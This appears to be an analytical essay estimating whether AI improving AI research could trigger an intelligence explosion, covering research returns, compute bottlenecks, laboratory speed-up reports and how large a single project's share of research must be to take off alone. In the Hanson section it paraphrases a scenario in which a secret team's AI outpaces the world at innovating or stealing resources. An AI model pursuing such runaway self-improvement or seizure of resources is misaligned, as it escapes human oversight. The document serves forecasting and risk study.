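This estimate is based on little evidence about long tasks. Tadepalli fitted the distribution to only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, but a research project can last months. Including tasks of one to four hours in the fit would cut capability returns to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which many research problems lack. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrowed a value from a model of automation in the wider economy.

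To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different set of plausible inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The 49% figure is the share of simulations that produced an intelligence explosion, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of one. It depends on ranges chosen to cover conflicting evidence. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in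 the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's model treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human only as an efficiency gain. This makes an explosion look less likely, because it leaves out one driven by superhuman judgement. The model also omits the computing that laboratories need for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely, since many economists consider computing the main obstacle.

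### The compute bottleneck

AI laboratories use a lot of computing to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that never directly became part of a public model. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Ho and Whitfill roughly calculated how much this matters, estimating that computing accounts for about two-thirds of laboratories' research spending and people for one-third. In a standard economic model, a 1% increase in labour alone then raises research effort by only a third of a percent. Feedback through labour is a third as strong, so r would have to exceed 3 to sustain acceleration. Equivalently, the threshold stays at 1 and the central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

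That model assumes a moderate degree of substitution between labour and computing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this directly. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff.

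They estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress, however much of the other a company has. In their basic model the elasticity was 2.58, because each 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages went with about 2.6% more computing per employee. At that value, extra AI labour could largely replace extra computing.

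The second model counts experiments nearly as large as the leading models, instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is near zero, adding researchers without running more large experiments would achieve almost nothing. An explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made the next one easier to find, in which case human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

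The data are not enough to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. This assumption also fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which is the most important quantity to observe for their second model.

Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's estimate of r, examines the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). If the elasticity is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace of software progress about 30-fold. The formula behind this result is

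research effort = (½ × computing^−0.2 + ½ × labour^−0.2)^−5

when both inputs count equally. As labour grows without limit, its term shrinks to nothing and leaves ½^−5, or 32, times the starting effort. At 30 times the current pace, a year of software progress would take 12 days. A bottleneck can therefore rule out endless acceleration and still allow a very large jump.

The constraint may also take time to bind. In the same formula, a 1% increase in labour at first raises research effort by half a percent, so the loop starts above the threshold if r is more than 2. It would start below the threshold with r at 1.89, but with r at 3, labour would have to grow 32-fold before the loop fell below it.

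Forethought replies that AI researchers could get more from each experiment. They could catch mistakes before a run begins, stop it once the answer is clear and choose more promising ideas. They could also test small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each small experiment needs, so the same hardware could run more of them.

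The reply works best if discoveries made on small models carry over to large ones. Josephson, describing research from the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing to find and test. This finding and the scale-dependent gains in Tadepalli's sources together favour the model with large experiments. AI researchers might still find better ways to work with small experiments, since human researchers had access to ever more computing and so had less reason to try.

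### Measuring the feedback directly

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a given gain in AI capability raises research productivity, so they don't have to specify how people, AI and experiments combine. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale built from many benchmarks.

Cunningham and colleagues start with an r of about 1, because software efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points. With r at 1, the next tripling takes three times as much research effort, so it will take just as long only if those seven points triple research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points slightly less than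 double productivity, which is not enough to sustain the acceleration.

In the nuclear pile analogy, 9% against a threshold of 15% corresponds to a k of about 0.6. The loop would multiply the progress from outside inputs by about 2.4, but would not speed up without them.

This result depends heavily on r. If r were 1.89 instead of 1, the required gain would fall to about 8% per point and the loop would already be above the threshold. If r were 0.8, the required gain would rise to 19%. The 9% figure is also weak because it is based on self-reported productivity. Technical workers in one METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about fourfold from its Claude Mythos Preview model. METR researchers who worked on the paper call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

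Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised trial to measure how much researchers benefit from extra capability. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. OpenAI has since asked its own researchers a related question (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff to keep leading coding agents for three months. The answers show that researchers find the agents very valuable, but the threshold depends on how much more valuable each new model is than the last, which the answers don't measure.

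### Diminishing returns and lossy self-improvement

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), doubts that self-improvement would accelerate, because good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note historical evidence for this premise: industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate.

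But β already allows for diminishing returns, which prevent acceleration only if they push r below 1. Computer chips, for example, needed more and more research, yet each doubling of cumulative effort produced several doublings of performance. Forethought cites historical estimates of r of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though both may be too high. Thorstad's argument is stronger as a claim about the long run, because returns must fall at some point.

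In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI, but expects so many practical problems in the feedback loop that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

One loss arises because AI can take over only narrow tasks. An agent can lower a model's error on a single test, but the best researchers make many improvements work together without damaging anything else. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty in later training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. Hopes for automation have been disappointed before, as when AutoML was expected to automate the design of AI models while Lambert was a doctoral student, but never changed Lambert's own work.

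Large numbers of agents may also add little. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to suggest the same ideas. People will still decide which projects get scarce computing power, especially when a single experiment is very expensive.

r already includes some of these losses, because λ allows for human researchers duplicating each other's work. But if copies of one model duplicate more work than people do, estimates of r based on human research will be too high. If λ were one-third lower and β unchanged, an r of 1.26 would fall to 0.84.

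The limit on supervision is less certain, because AI may take over more of that work. OpenAI's usage figures suggest that the researchers there who use AI most have not reached this limit. In October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, twice as much as in September. These figures measure usage rather than output, though, and some of the usage may have been the repetition that Lambert describes.

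### What laboratories report

Laboratories can observe their own research more closely than outsiders can, but their accounts differ. In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and it attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment.

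At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the Financial Times. He attributed the company's faster development and better models to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) adds that Google intends to keep people overseeing the process.

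The two statements may not conflict, since something could have changed in a month, or AI could have contributed to the new models without raising the overall pace much. Neither news report includes a measured speed-up, so the October figures are better evidence of how fast research was moving. But the 88% figure doesn't measure speed either, because a person who steers every change can still make many more changes with AI than without it.

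In OpenAI's figures, its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models. Some of this gap may reflect how long the tasks were. If it doesn't, a single time horizon is a poor guide to the share of research that AI can do, and Tadepalli's capability estimate becomes less reliable.

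The largest reported speed-up is at Anthropic, which METR investigated with unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a commentary on METR's findings, reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It found no bottleneck or sharp fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

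An estimate of one laboratory's speed-up was also the main reason the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress.

### What a twofold speed-up can show

A laboratory can double its pace of research while its feedback loop is still below the threshold. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, if each point of capability raises research productivity by 9%, productivity doubles after eight points. At the threshold rate of 15%, it doubles after five. A doubling alone therefore does not show whether the loop has reached the threshold. An observer would also need to know how much more capable the AI had become over the same period, and how much of the change came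 from other inputs.

Those other inputs have been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory that shifts this much computing to AI labour should speed up even if its models do not improve. But it cannot keep doing so, because the share cannot exceed 100%. Some of the acceleration in 2026 may therefore be a large one-time gain rather than the start of a self-sustaining rise.

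A more useful sign would be an increase in the gain from each new point of capability, which Cunningham and colleagues think has been happening. As AI takes on more research tasks, a larger fraction of each gain survives, so the loop could cross the threshold even if r stays the same. A measurement below the threshold in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that the loop will still be below it in 2027.

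A measurement above the threshold would not settle what happens in future either. The best long record for language models, from 2012 to 2023, covers about 16 doublings of efficiency, during which staff and computing also grew quickly. In an intelligence explosion, research labour would rise much faster while computing stayed fixed, and Forethought's rough upper limit of a trillion-fold improvement leaves room for about 40 more doublings. The record does not show that r would stay the same over that range. Strictly speaking, Tadepalli's conditions apply to technology that improves without limit, which no past data can cover. Above both thresholds, Tadepalli's equations also produce singular growth, but they do not include a minimum cycle time, which Ord shows would prevent it.

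Forethought expects r to reach zero at the physical limits of software, so any explosion would eventually slow. Software could still improve a lot before then. If r stayed at 1.25 for ten doublings, with λ at 1, and then fell below 1, software would by that point be about 1,000 times as efficient as when the acceleration began, and improving four times as fast.

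## What share of total research must a project do before its own improvement matters?

Estimates of r treat AI research as one large loop, in which better AI makes everyone's work more productive. A single laboratory's loop is smaller, because the laboratory gets many of its methods from universities, chip designers, software companies and rival laboratories. Suppose a laboratory does 1% of the research that is useful to it, and its AI doubles the laboratory's productivity. The total useful research then rises from 100 units to 101, so the laboratory's progress speeds up by only 1%.

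A project's research share, s, is the fraction of useful research that it does itself. Since 2008, Hanson has argued that any single AI project would have too small a share to take off alone, however good it was at improving itself. The disagreement is about whether the share has to stay small, not about the arithmetic.

### UberTool and Engelbart

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson made the argument with an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools can sometimes improve each other in a circle, where tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. UberTool thinks it has found a set of tools for which this circle is unusually strong. It plans to spend millions of dollars improving them, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a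 tiny chance. He noted that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. He then led a skilled team that built much of what he had described. In San Francisco in 1968, the team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, decades before most people used any of them.

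Engelbart's team had a head start on tools that improve tools, but this was not enough for it to pull away from everyone else. The tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that it would have helped much if Engelbart had travelled through time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

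Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world, partly because he thought the tools helped with only the visible part of intellectual work. Someone who expects word processing to make writers 20% more productive may be overestimating tenfold how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2%, because writers find good sentences and arguments in their heads, where the software can't help.

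The rest of Yudkowsky's explanation was that far more research happens outside any one company. He imagined a company whose tools make its staff 50% more productive, which leads to further gains of 10% and then 1%, or about 67% in total. If a thousand times as many people work on the same problems elsewhere, total progress rises by less than 0.07%. In another example, a company creates only 1% of the progress it uses, so a 50% improvement becomes 0.5%. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction. He added that a 0.5% gain is easy to lose, since companies and universities routinely put obstacles in front of their scientists that waste more than 10% of their potential.

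Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed about tools but not about AI. Yudkowsky argued that the outcome would be different if UberTool were itself a mind, because it could take over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders do, and its share would grow. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should succeed where a small team with excellent tools had failed.

Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a clear vision and a head start are not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because every gain in his project depended on people whose abilities stayed the same.

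### Later versions of Hanson's argument

In 2013, Yudkowsky summarised what he took to be Hanson's view, noting that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, no single agent can contribute more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, even once AI is as capable as a person. For some time, an AI would therefore improve mostly through the world economy's contributions to AI research, and only slightly through its work on itself.

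That is plausible for an AI that amounts to one more researcher in a world of billions of people. But a project can run many copies of its AI, and their combined research is what matters.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later version from Hanson's book. In the scenario that Hanson rejects, a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds a powerful new design for AI and keeps it secret. Within days to months, the team's AI becomes better than the rest of the world combined at innovating or stealing resources. Hanson compared this to a comic book plot and gave 15 reasons to doubt it. For example, he wrote that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research, that better algorithms seemed to depend on better hardware, and that most research progress did not come from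 a few geniuses. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who thought that the works Hanson cited supported his claims much less strongly than his wording implied.

Most of these reasons count against a team that starts with almost nothing, but they are weaker against a project that already does a tenth or a quarter of the relevant research. Whether any laboratory does that much is an empirical question.

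### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

In *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about machines that surpass people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a simple equation for the growth of machine intelligence:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Early on, most of the effort comes from people outside the system. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point beyond which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions.

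Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gave no units for any of these quantities. Benthall makes the equation more definite by splitting optimization power into two parts, which in slightly different notation gives

rate of improvement = (a × I + b) ÷ R

Suppose a system with intelligence I puts effort a × I into improving itself, and people outside it contribute effort b. The crossover comes when a × I equals b, at which point the system supplies half of the total effort. If outside effort stays fixed, the system's share rises as it becomes more intelligent.

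Even past the crossover, growth accelerates in the sense that matters for the threshold, a rising percentage rate, only if recalcitrance (R) falls as the system improves. If R is constant, the percentage rate falls toward a steady value, because a fixed amount of outside help adds proportionally less to a more capable system. Benthall takes the eventual growth at a steady percentage rate to be Bostrom's intelligence explosion. In Jones's law with λ at 1, this is the borderline case in which r is exactly 1. If R rises in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes linear, which corresponds to an r of 0.5.

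Benthall argues that recalcitrance will rise. A system that makes predictions can improve its own algorithms, but it cannot do better than a perfect calculation or run faster than its hardware allows. To improve further, it needs better data and faster machines, which it has to get from the outside world. This extends Hanson's argument from ideas to other inputs, since a project that does all its own research may still depend on others for chips and data. But the fact that limits exist does not mean that current systems are near them.

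### How far away is the crossover?

Bostrom concluded that a takeoff lasting minutes to years was more likely than one lasting decades. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from a 2014 online reading group on his book, sets out the argument in ten steps. It identifies the most controversial step as the claim that either progress before the crossover will be explosive or the crossover will be close.

Bostrom expected optimization power to increase once AI reached human level, because success would attract interest and investment. One participant in the reading group objected that this was very far from showing that a project would grow large enough to rival the world in producing useful inputs for itself, since projects of many kinds attract more effort all the time without doing so. The participant asked how much optimization power would grow and where the crossover was, because at least one of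 the two would have to be unusual for a project to take over the world. Bostrom had given no figure for either. The participant considered the argument insufficient but did not say its conclusion was false.

More effort may not even bring much more progress. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but the post finds surprisingly little relationship between that funding and several measures of technical progress. This is only one example, but it was chosen before the result was seen.

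A project might also get a sudden boost from resources it had not used before. Bostrom suggested that a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet, or run on much more hardware. A reading-group comment replied that developers would probably have exploited such easy gains before reaching human-level AI. For reading, this has largely proved correct, since developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text from the start.

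*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only very slightly sooner. If Google's products instead helped with everything its staff did, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, which the post treats as the crossover.

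The example is about how much of a project's own work its products help with, not the project's share of all useful research. Multiplying the two fractions gives the share of all useful research that the products help with. If Google did a tenth of the research it relied on, making its staff 10% more productive would raise the total by 1%, and outsiders would still account for most of its progress.

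The post also compares two imaginary projects that each start a tenth as large as the world and grow at the same initial pace. The first produces all its own inputs, while the second initially gets most of its help from the world. The first takes off much sooner, and the second does not reach the crossover until it is as large as the world.

The self-reliant project grows faster only because the two projects start at the same pace. In Bostrom's equation with constant recalcitrance, a self-reliant project that grows by about 10% a month reaches the size of the world in 23 months, while one that starts at the same pace with outside help takes 66 months. But to match that starting pace without help, the self-reliant project has to get 11 times as much from each unit of effort. If a unit of effort achieves the same in both projects, the one without help takes almost four times as long. A project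 can raise its share to 100% by ignoring everyone else's work, but that would usually slow it down.

### The speed-up needed to reach the crossover

A simple calculation shows how large a project would have to become. It is an illustration, not an estimate from any of these writers. Assume that the project receives all useful outside research, that outsiders do not use the project's AI, and that they keep working at the same rate. If the project becomes m times as productive, then

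total research = (1 − s) + s × m

The project reaches the crossover when its own part, s × m, equals the outside part, 1 − s. It therefore needs an internal speed-up of m = (1 − s)/s.

| Starting share | Speed-up needed for crossover | Total research at crossover, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 1.98 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 1.8 times |
| 25% | 3 times | 1.5 times |

A project that starts with 1% of all research must become 99 times as productive to match the rest of the world, and by then total research worldwide has not quite doubled. A project that starts with 25% needs to become only three times as productive to match the rest.

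A project's share of total research grows only if its output grows faster than everyone else's, which will probably be growing too. Suppose a project doing 10% of the research becomes nine times as productive. Its share rises to 50% if everyone else's output stays the same, but only to 25% if other AI systems triple everyone else's productivity. Outside effort may also grow because the technology is working. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, J. Storrs Hall predicted that money and talent would flow into AI long before any system took off through self-improvement, as happened in aviation after the Wright brothers demonstrated their aircraft in Paris. Any of that money that went to a leading project's rivals would tend to reduce the project's share.

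### When a private loop can sustain acceleration

At the crossover, half of the project's progress comes from its own work. Whether its progress then speeds up without further outside growth also depends on r. Suppose the project currently does a fraction q of all effective research, and AI does all of the project's part. Making the AI 1% more productive then raises total research by q%. Applying Jones's law as before, the private loop sustains acceleration only if r × q is greater than 1, or

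q > 1/r

The required speed-up from a starting share of s is (1 − s)/(s × (r − 1)).

| r | Current share needed | Speed-up from a 1% share | From a 10% share | From a 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| 1.25 | 80% | 396 times | 36 times | 12 times |
| 1.07 | 93% | 1,414 times | 129 times | 43 times |

The crossover and the threshold coincide only when r is 2. If r is 1.25, a project whose own work supplies 60% of its progress has passed the crossover but is still below the threshold. If r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, the project must do nearly all the effective research itself. If r is 1 or less, no share is large enough. The requirement is stricter if people do part of the project's research, because only the part that improves with AI counts towards q.

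A project's share of total research rises as its AI improves. A project that starts with 10% contributes 3.6 units of research after a 36-fold speed-up, while everyone else contributes 0.9, so its share is then 80%. A starting share of 10% therefore does not rule out runaway growth, but it can delay it for a long time because the easier ideas run out while the share is rising.

Suppose r is 1.25, λ is 1, outside research stays constant and the project's first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The next four doublings take about 9, 13, 16 and 18 months. The project reaches the 36-fold speed-up after almost five and a half years, and doublings start getting shorter only after that. In the earlier example, where r and the first doubling time were the same but AI did all the research, infinitely many doublings fitted into 46 months.

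These figures support Hanson's doubts about very small projects. With r at 1.25, a project with 1% of the research would have to become about 400 times as productive while everyone else failed to copy it or build anything similar. But the figures also support Yudkowsky's point that an AI, unlike a word processor, can increase its own share. A project that starts with a quarter of the research would need only a 12-fold lead in productivity.

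### Secrecy and duplicated work

A project that keeps its discoveries secret can still read what everyone else publishes. At first, secrecy doesn't reduce how much it learns from outsiders. Over time, though, outsiders will spend some of their effort rediscovering what the project already knows, and that work is useless to it.

Suppose the project does 10 units of research and outsiders do 90, but half of the outside work repeats the project's own secret discoveries. Only 45 outside units are useful, so the project's share rises from 10% to 18%, and the speed-up it needs for the crossover falls from 9 times to 4.5 times. The project is closer to the crossover only because it gets less outside help. Total useful research has fallen from 100 units to 55, so the project is improving at little more than half its former pace.

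Incompatible designs also raise a project's share of the research that is useful to it. In one extreme scenario that Yudkowsky described in 2013, AI systems differ so much that an improvement to one is of little use to the rest. Each project then does most of the research that is useful to it, even if the world as a whole does far more. At the other extreme, AI systems are similar enough to trade code and knowledge freely, so almost all the improvement in any one system comes from outside. Yudkowsky leaned towards the first scenario, mainly because he expected large returns to self-improvement and partly because AI designs were so diverse. He granted that chess programs had improved faster once their developers began sharing code.

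Secrecy also costs a small project money. Yudkowsky described UberTool as choosing between giving its own people a 10% boost and selling the tool so that many people get one. If the company does 1% of the research, keeping the boost private would speed up its progress by only 0.1%, so selling is likely to be better. A project that does most of the research has much more reason to keep its AI to itself.

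Duplicated work among copies of the project's own AI increases the labour needed for a given speed-up. If useful research rises only with the square root of the project's labour, a ninefold speed-up would take 81 times as much labour, and a 99-fold speed-up almost 10,000 times as much.

If the project shares its AI, outsiders become more productive too. Suppose it does 10% of all research, and every 1% improvement in its AI makes outsiders 0.5% more productive. Total research then rises by 0.1% through the project's own work and by 0.45% through everyone else's, or 0.55% altogether. When r is 2, the threshold is 0.5%, so the combined loop is just above it and the whole field accelerates, though the project's private loop is far below it.

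### Laboratories that are supercritical only together

Burtsev extends the reproduction number to several laboratories using a matrix, or grid of numbers. Each number measures how much an improvement at one laboratory contributes to the next round of improvement at another laboratory or at the same one. It accounts for how much harder further progress has become at the receiving laboratory.

Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, each have an internal reproduction number of 0.5. If they worked alone, the effect of a small extra improvement would halve in every round. But each also receives 0.3 of every improvement made by each of the other two. The table follows one extra unit of improvement that starts at A.

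| Round | At A | At B | At C | Total | At A, if it worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.441 | 0.441 | 1.331 | 0.125 |

The total grows by 10% each round, because every improvement leads to 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1 new ones. The field is supercritical, although each laboratory would be subcritical alone. When laboratories differ from each other, the equivalent of 1.1 is the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which the total is eventually multiplied each round. In Burtsev's model, the field is above the threshold when the spectral radius exceeds 1.

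Similarly, two pieces of uranium that are each too small to sustain a chain reaction can sustain one when they are close together, because neutrons that escape from one piece can split nuclei in the other.

By the third round, the extra improvement has spread almost evenly, and less than half of each laboratory's gains come from its own earlier work (0.5 out of 1.1, or about 45%). No laboratory has reached the crossover, yet the field is already above the threshold. Hanson's argument about shares therefore counts against one project running away from the rest of the world, but it does not rule out an intelligence explosion across many projects.

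A single laboratory's decision can move the field across the threshold. If A stops sharing but keeps learning from the others, B and C have only each other's improvements to add to their own. The joint factor falls from 1.1 to 0.8, and the whole field, including A, becomes subcritical. If all three stop sharing, the factor falls to 0.5.

The calculation assumes that what a laboratory learns from one rival adds fully to what it learns from another. But laboratories often make the same discovery at about the same time, and the second copy adds little. If this halved the value of every transfer, the joint factor would again be 0.8. Counting the discoveries that pass between laboratories would therefore overstate how close the field is to the threshold, unless the count left out repeats.

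### Closed, open and global competition

Burtsev also simulates three ways of organising AI research. In the closed scenario, three laboratories share little. The leader starts exactly at the threshold on its own, and the other two are below it. In the open scenario, three laboratories share much more, and each would be subcritical alone. In the global scenario, national or regional blocs compete. Each would also be subcritical alone, but transfer between the leading blocs raises their joint reproduction number to about 1.15.

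The times below are the years from 2026 until the first laboratory or bloc reaches each level. For comparison, with a single actor, the weakly supercritical model on which Burtsev based the scenarios reaches AGI after 12.9 years and superintelligence after 24.7.

| Scenario | Research effort, compared with the single-actor case | Delay before an improvement helps research | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
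|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

All the settings are illustrative, so the dates have no value as predictions. Each scenario also changes several settings at once, so it is hard to attribute a difference in timing to any one of them.

Laboratories in the open scenario reach AGI slightly sooner than those in the closed scenario, and superintelligence almost four years sooner. They do so even though the closed laboratories put in more effort, have a shorter delay, and have a leader with a stronger internal loop than any open laboratory. In the model, the difference must come from the improvements the open laboratories pass to each other.

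The global scenario has 1.5 times the effort of the open one and reaches AGI first. It then takes longer to go from AGI to superintelligence, because its blocs share less and improvements take twice as long to have an effect. In Burtsev's model, extra effort doesn't change the reproduction number. A race that doubled spending but cut off exchange between rivals could therefore speed up AI progress at first while moving the field further below the threshold.

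## How large are the leading projects' shares, and how quickly do their discoveries spread?

Nobody counts useful AI research directly, so no company can look up its share. Outsiders can estimate research inputs, such as computing power and staff, but a company's estimated share depends on which input they use.

### Shares of the world's AI computing

The best data are on computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). By then, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, but new chips take time to install. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The table's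 last two columns divide each developer's computing power by these two totals.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
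| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |

OpenAI probably had the largest share, but its range overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's. The figures leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those chips might add 25% to OpenAI's total, but OpenAI doesn't control them and could not move them to research.

Shares look very different when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Google owns about a quarter of the world's total. Roughly half of that serves its cloud business, and some of the rest runs products such as recommendation systems, so Google DeepMind probably gets less than half of Google's computing power. If Google gave DeepMind all of it, DeepMind's share of the world's total would rise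 to about 25% without any new chips. Rental contracts can also change shares. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, whose 300,000 H100-equivalents equal a quarter of what Anthropic was using a few months earlier.

The leaders' shares are growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If both kept up that pace, OpenAI would end 2026 with 15% to 19% of the total. Anthropic may be growing faster, since its spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the two companies started with 20% between them and kept quadrupling while the world tripled, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights*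 puts growth in the computing power of newly sold chips at about 2.5-fold a year.

### How much of the computing goes to research

Developers also use their chips to serve customers, so a developer's share of computing may differ from its share of research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Anthropic puts a larger share into research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, up from at least 52% a year earlier.

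OpenAI's share of the world's research computing also depends on how everyone else uses their chips, which nobody has measured. The table assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running and that each of the five developers used half of its chips for research.

| Part of all other AI computing that does relevant research | OpenAI's share of research computing |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| 10% | 22% |
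| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 11% |

The last row probably understates OpenAI's share, because much of the other computing power is used to run finished models and recommendation systems. But the first row leaves out Chinese laboratories, universities and the research that Microsoft and Amazon do themselves.

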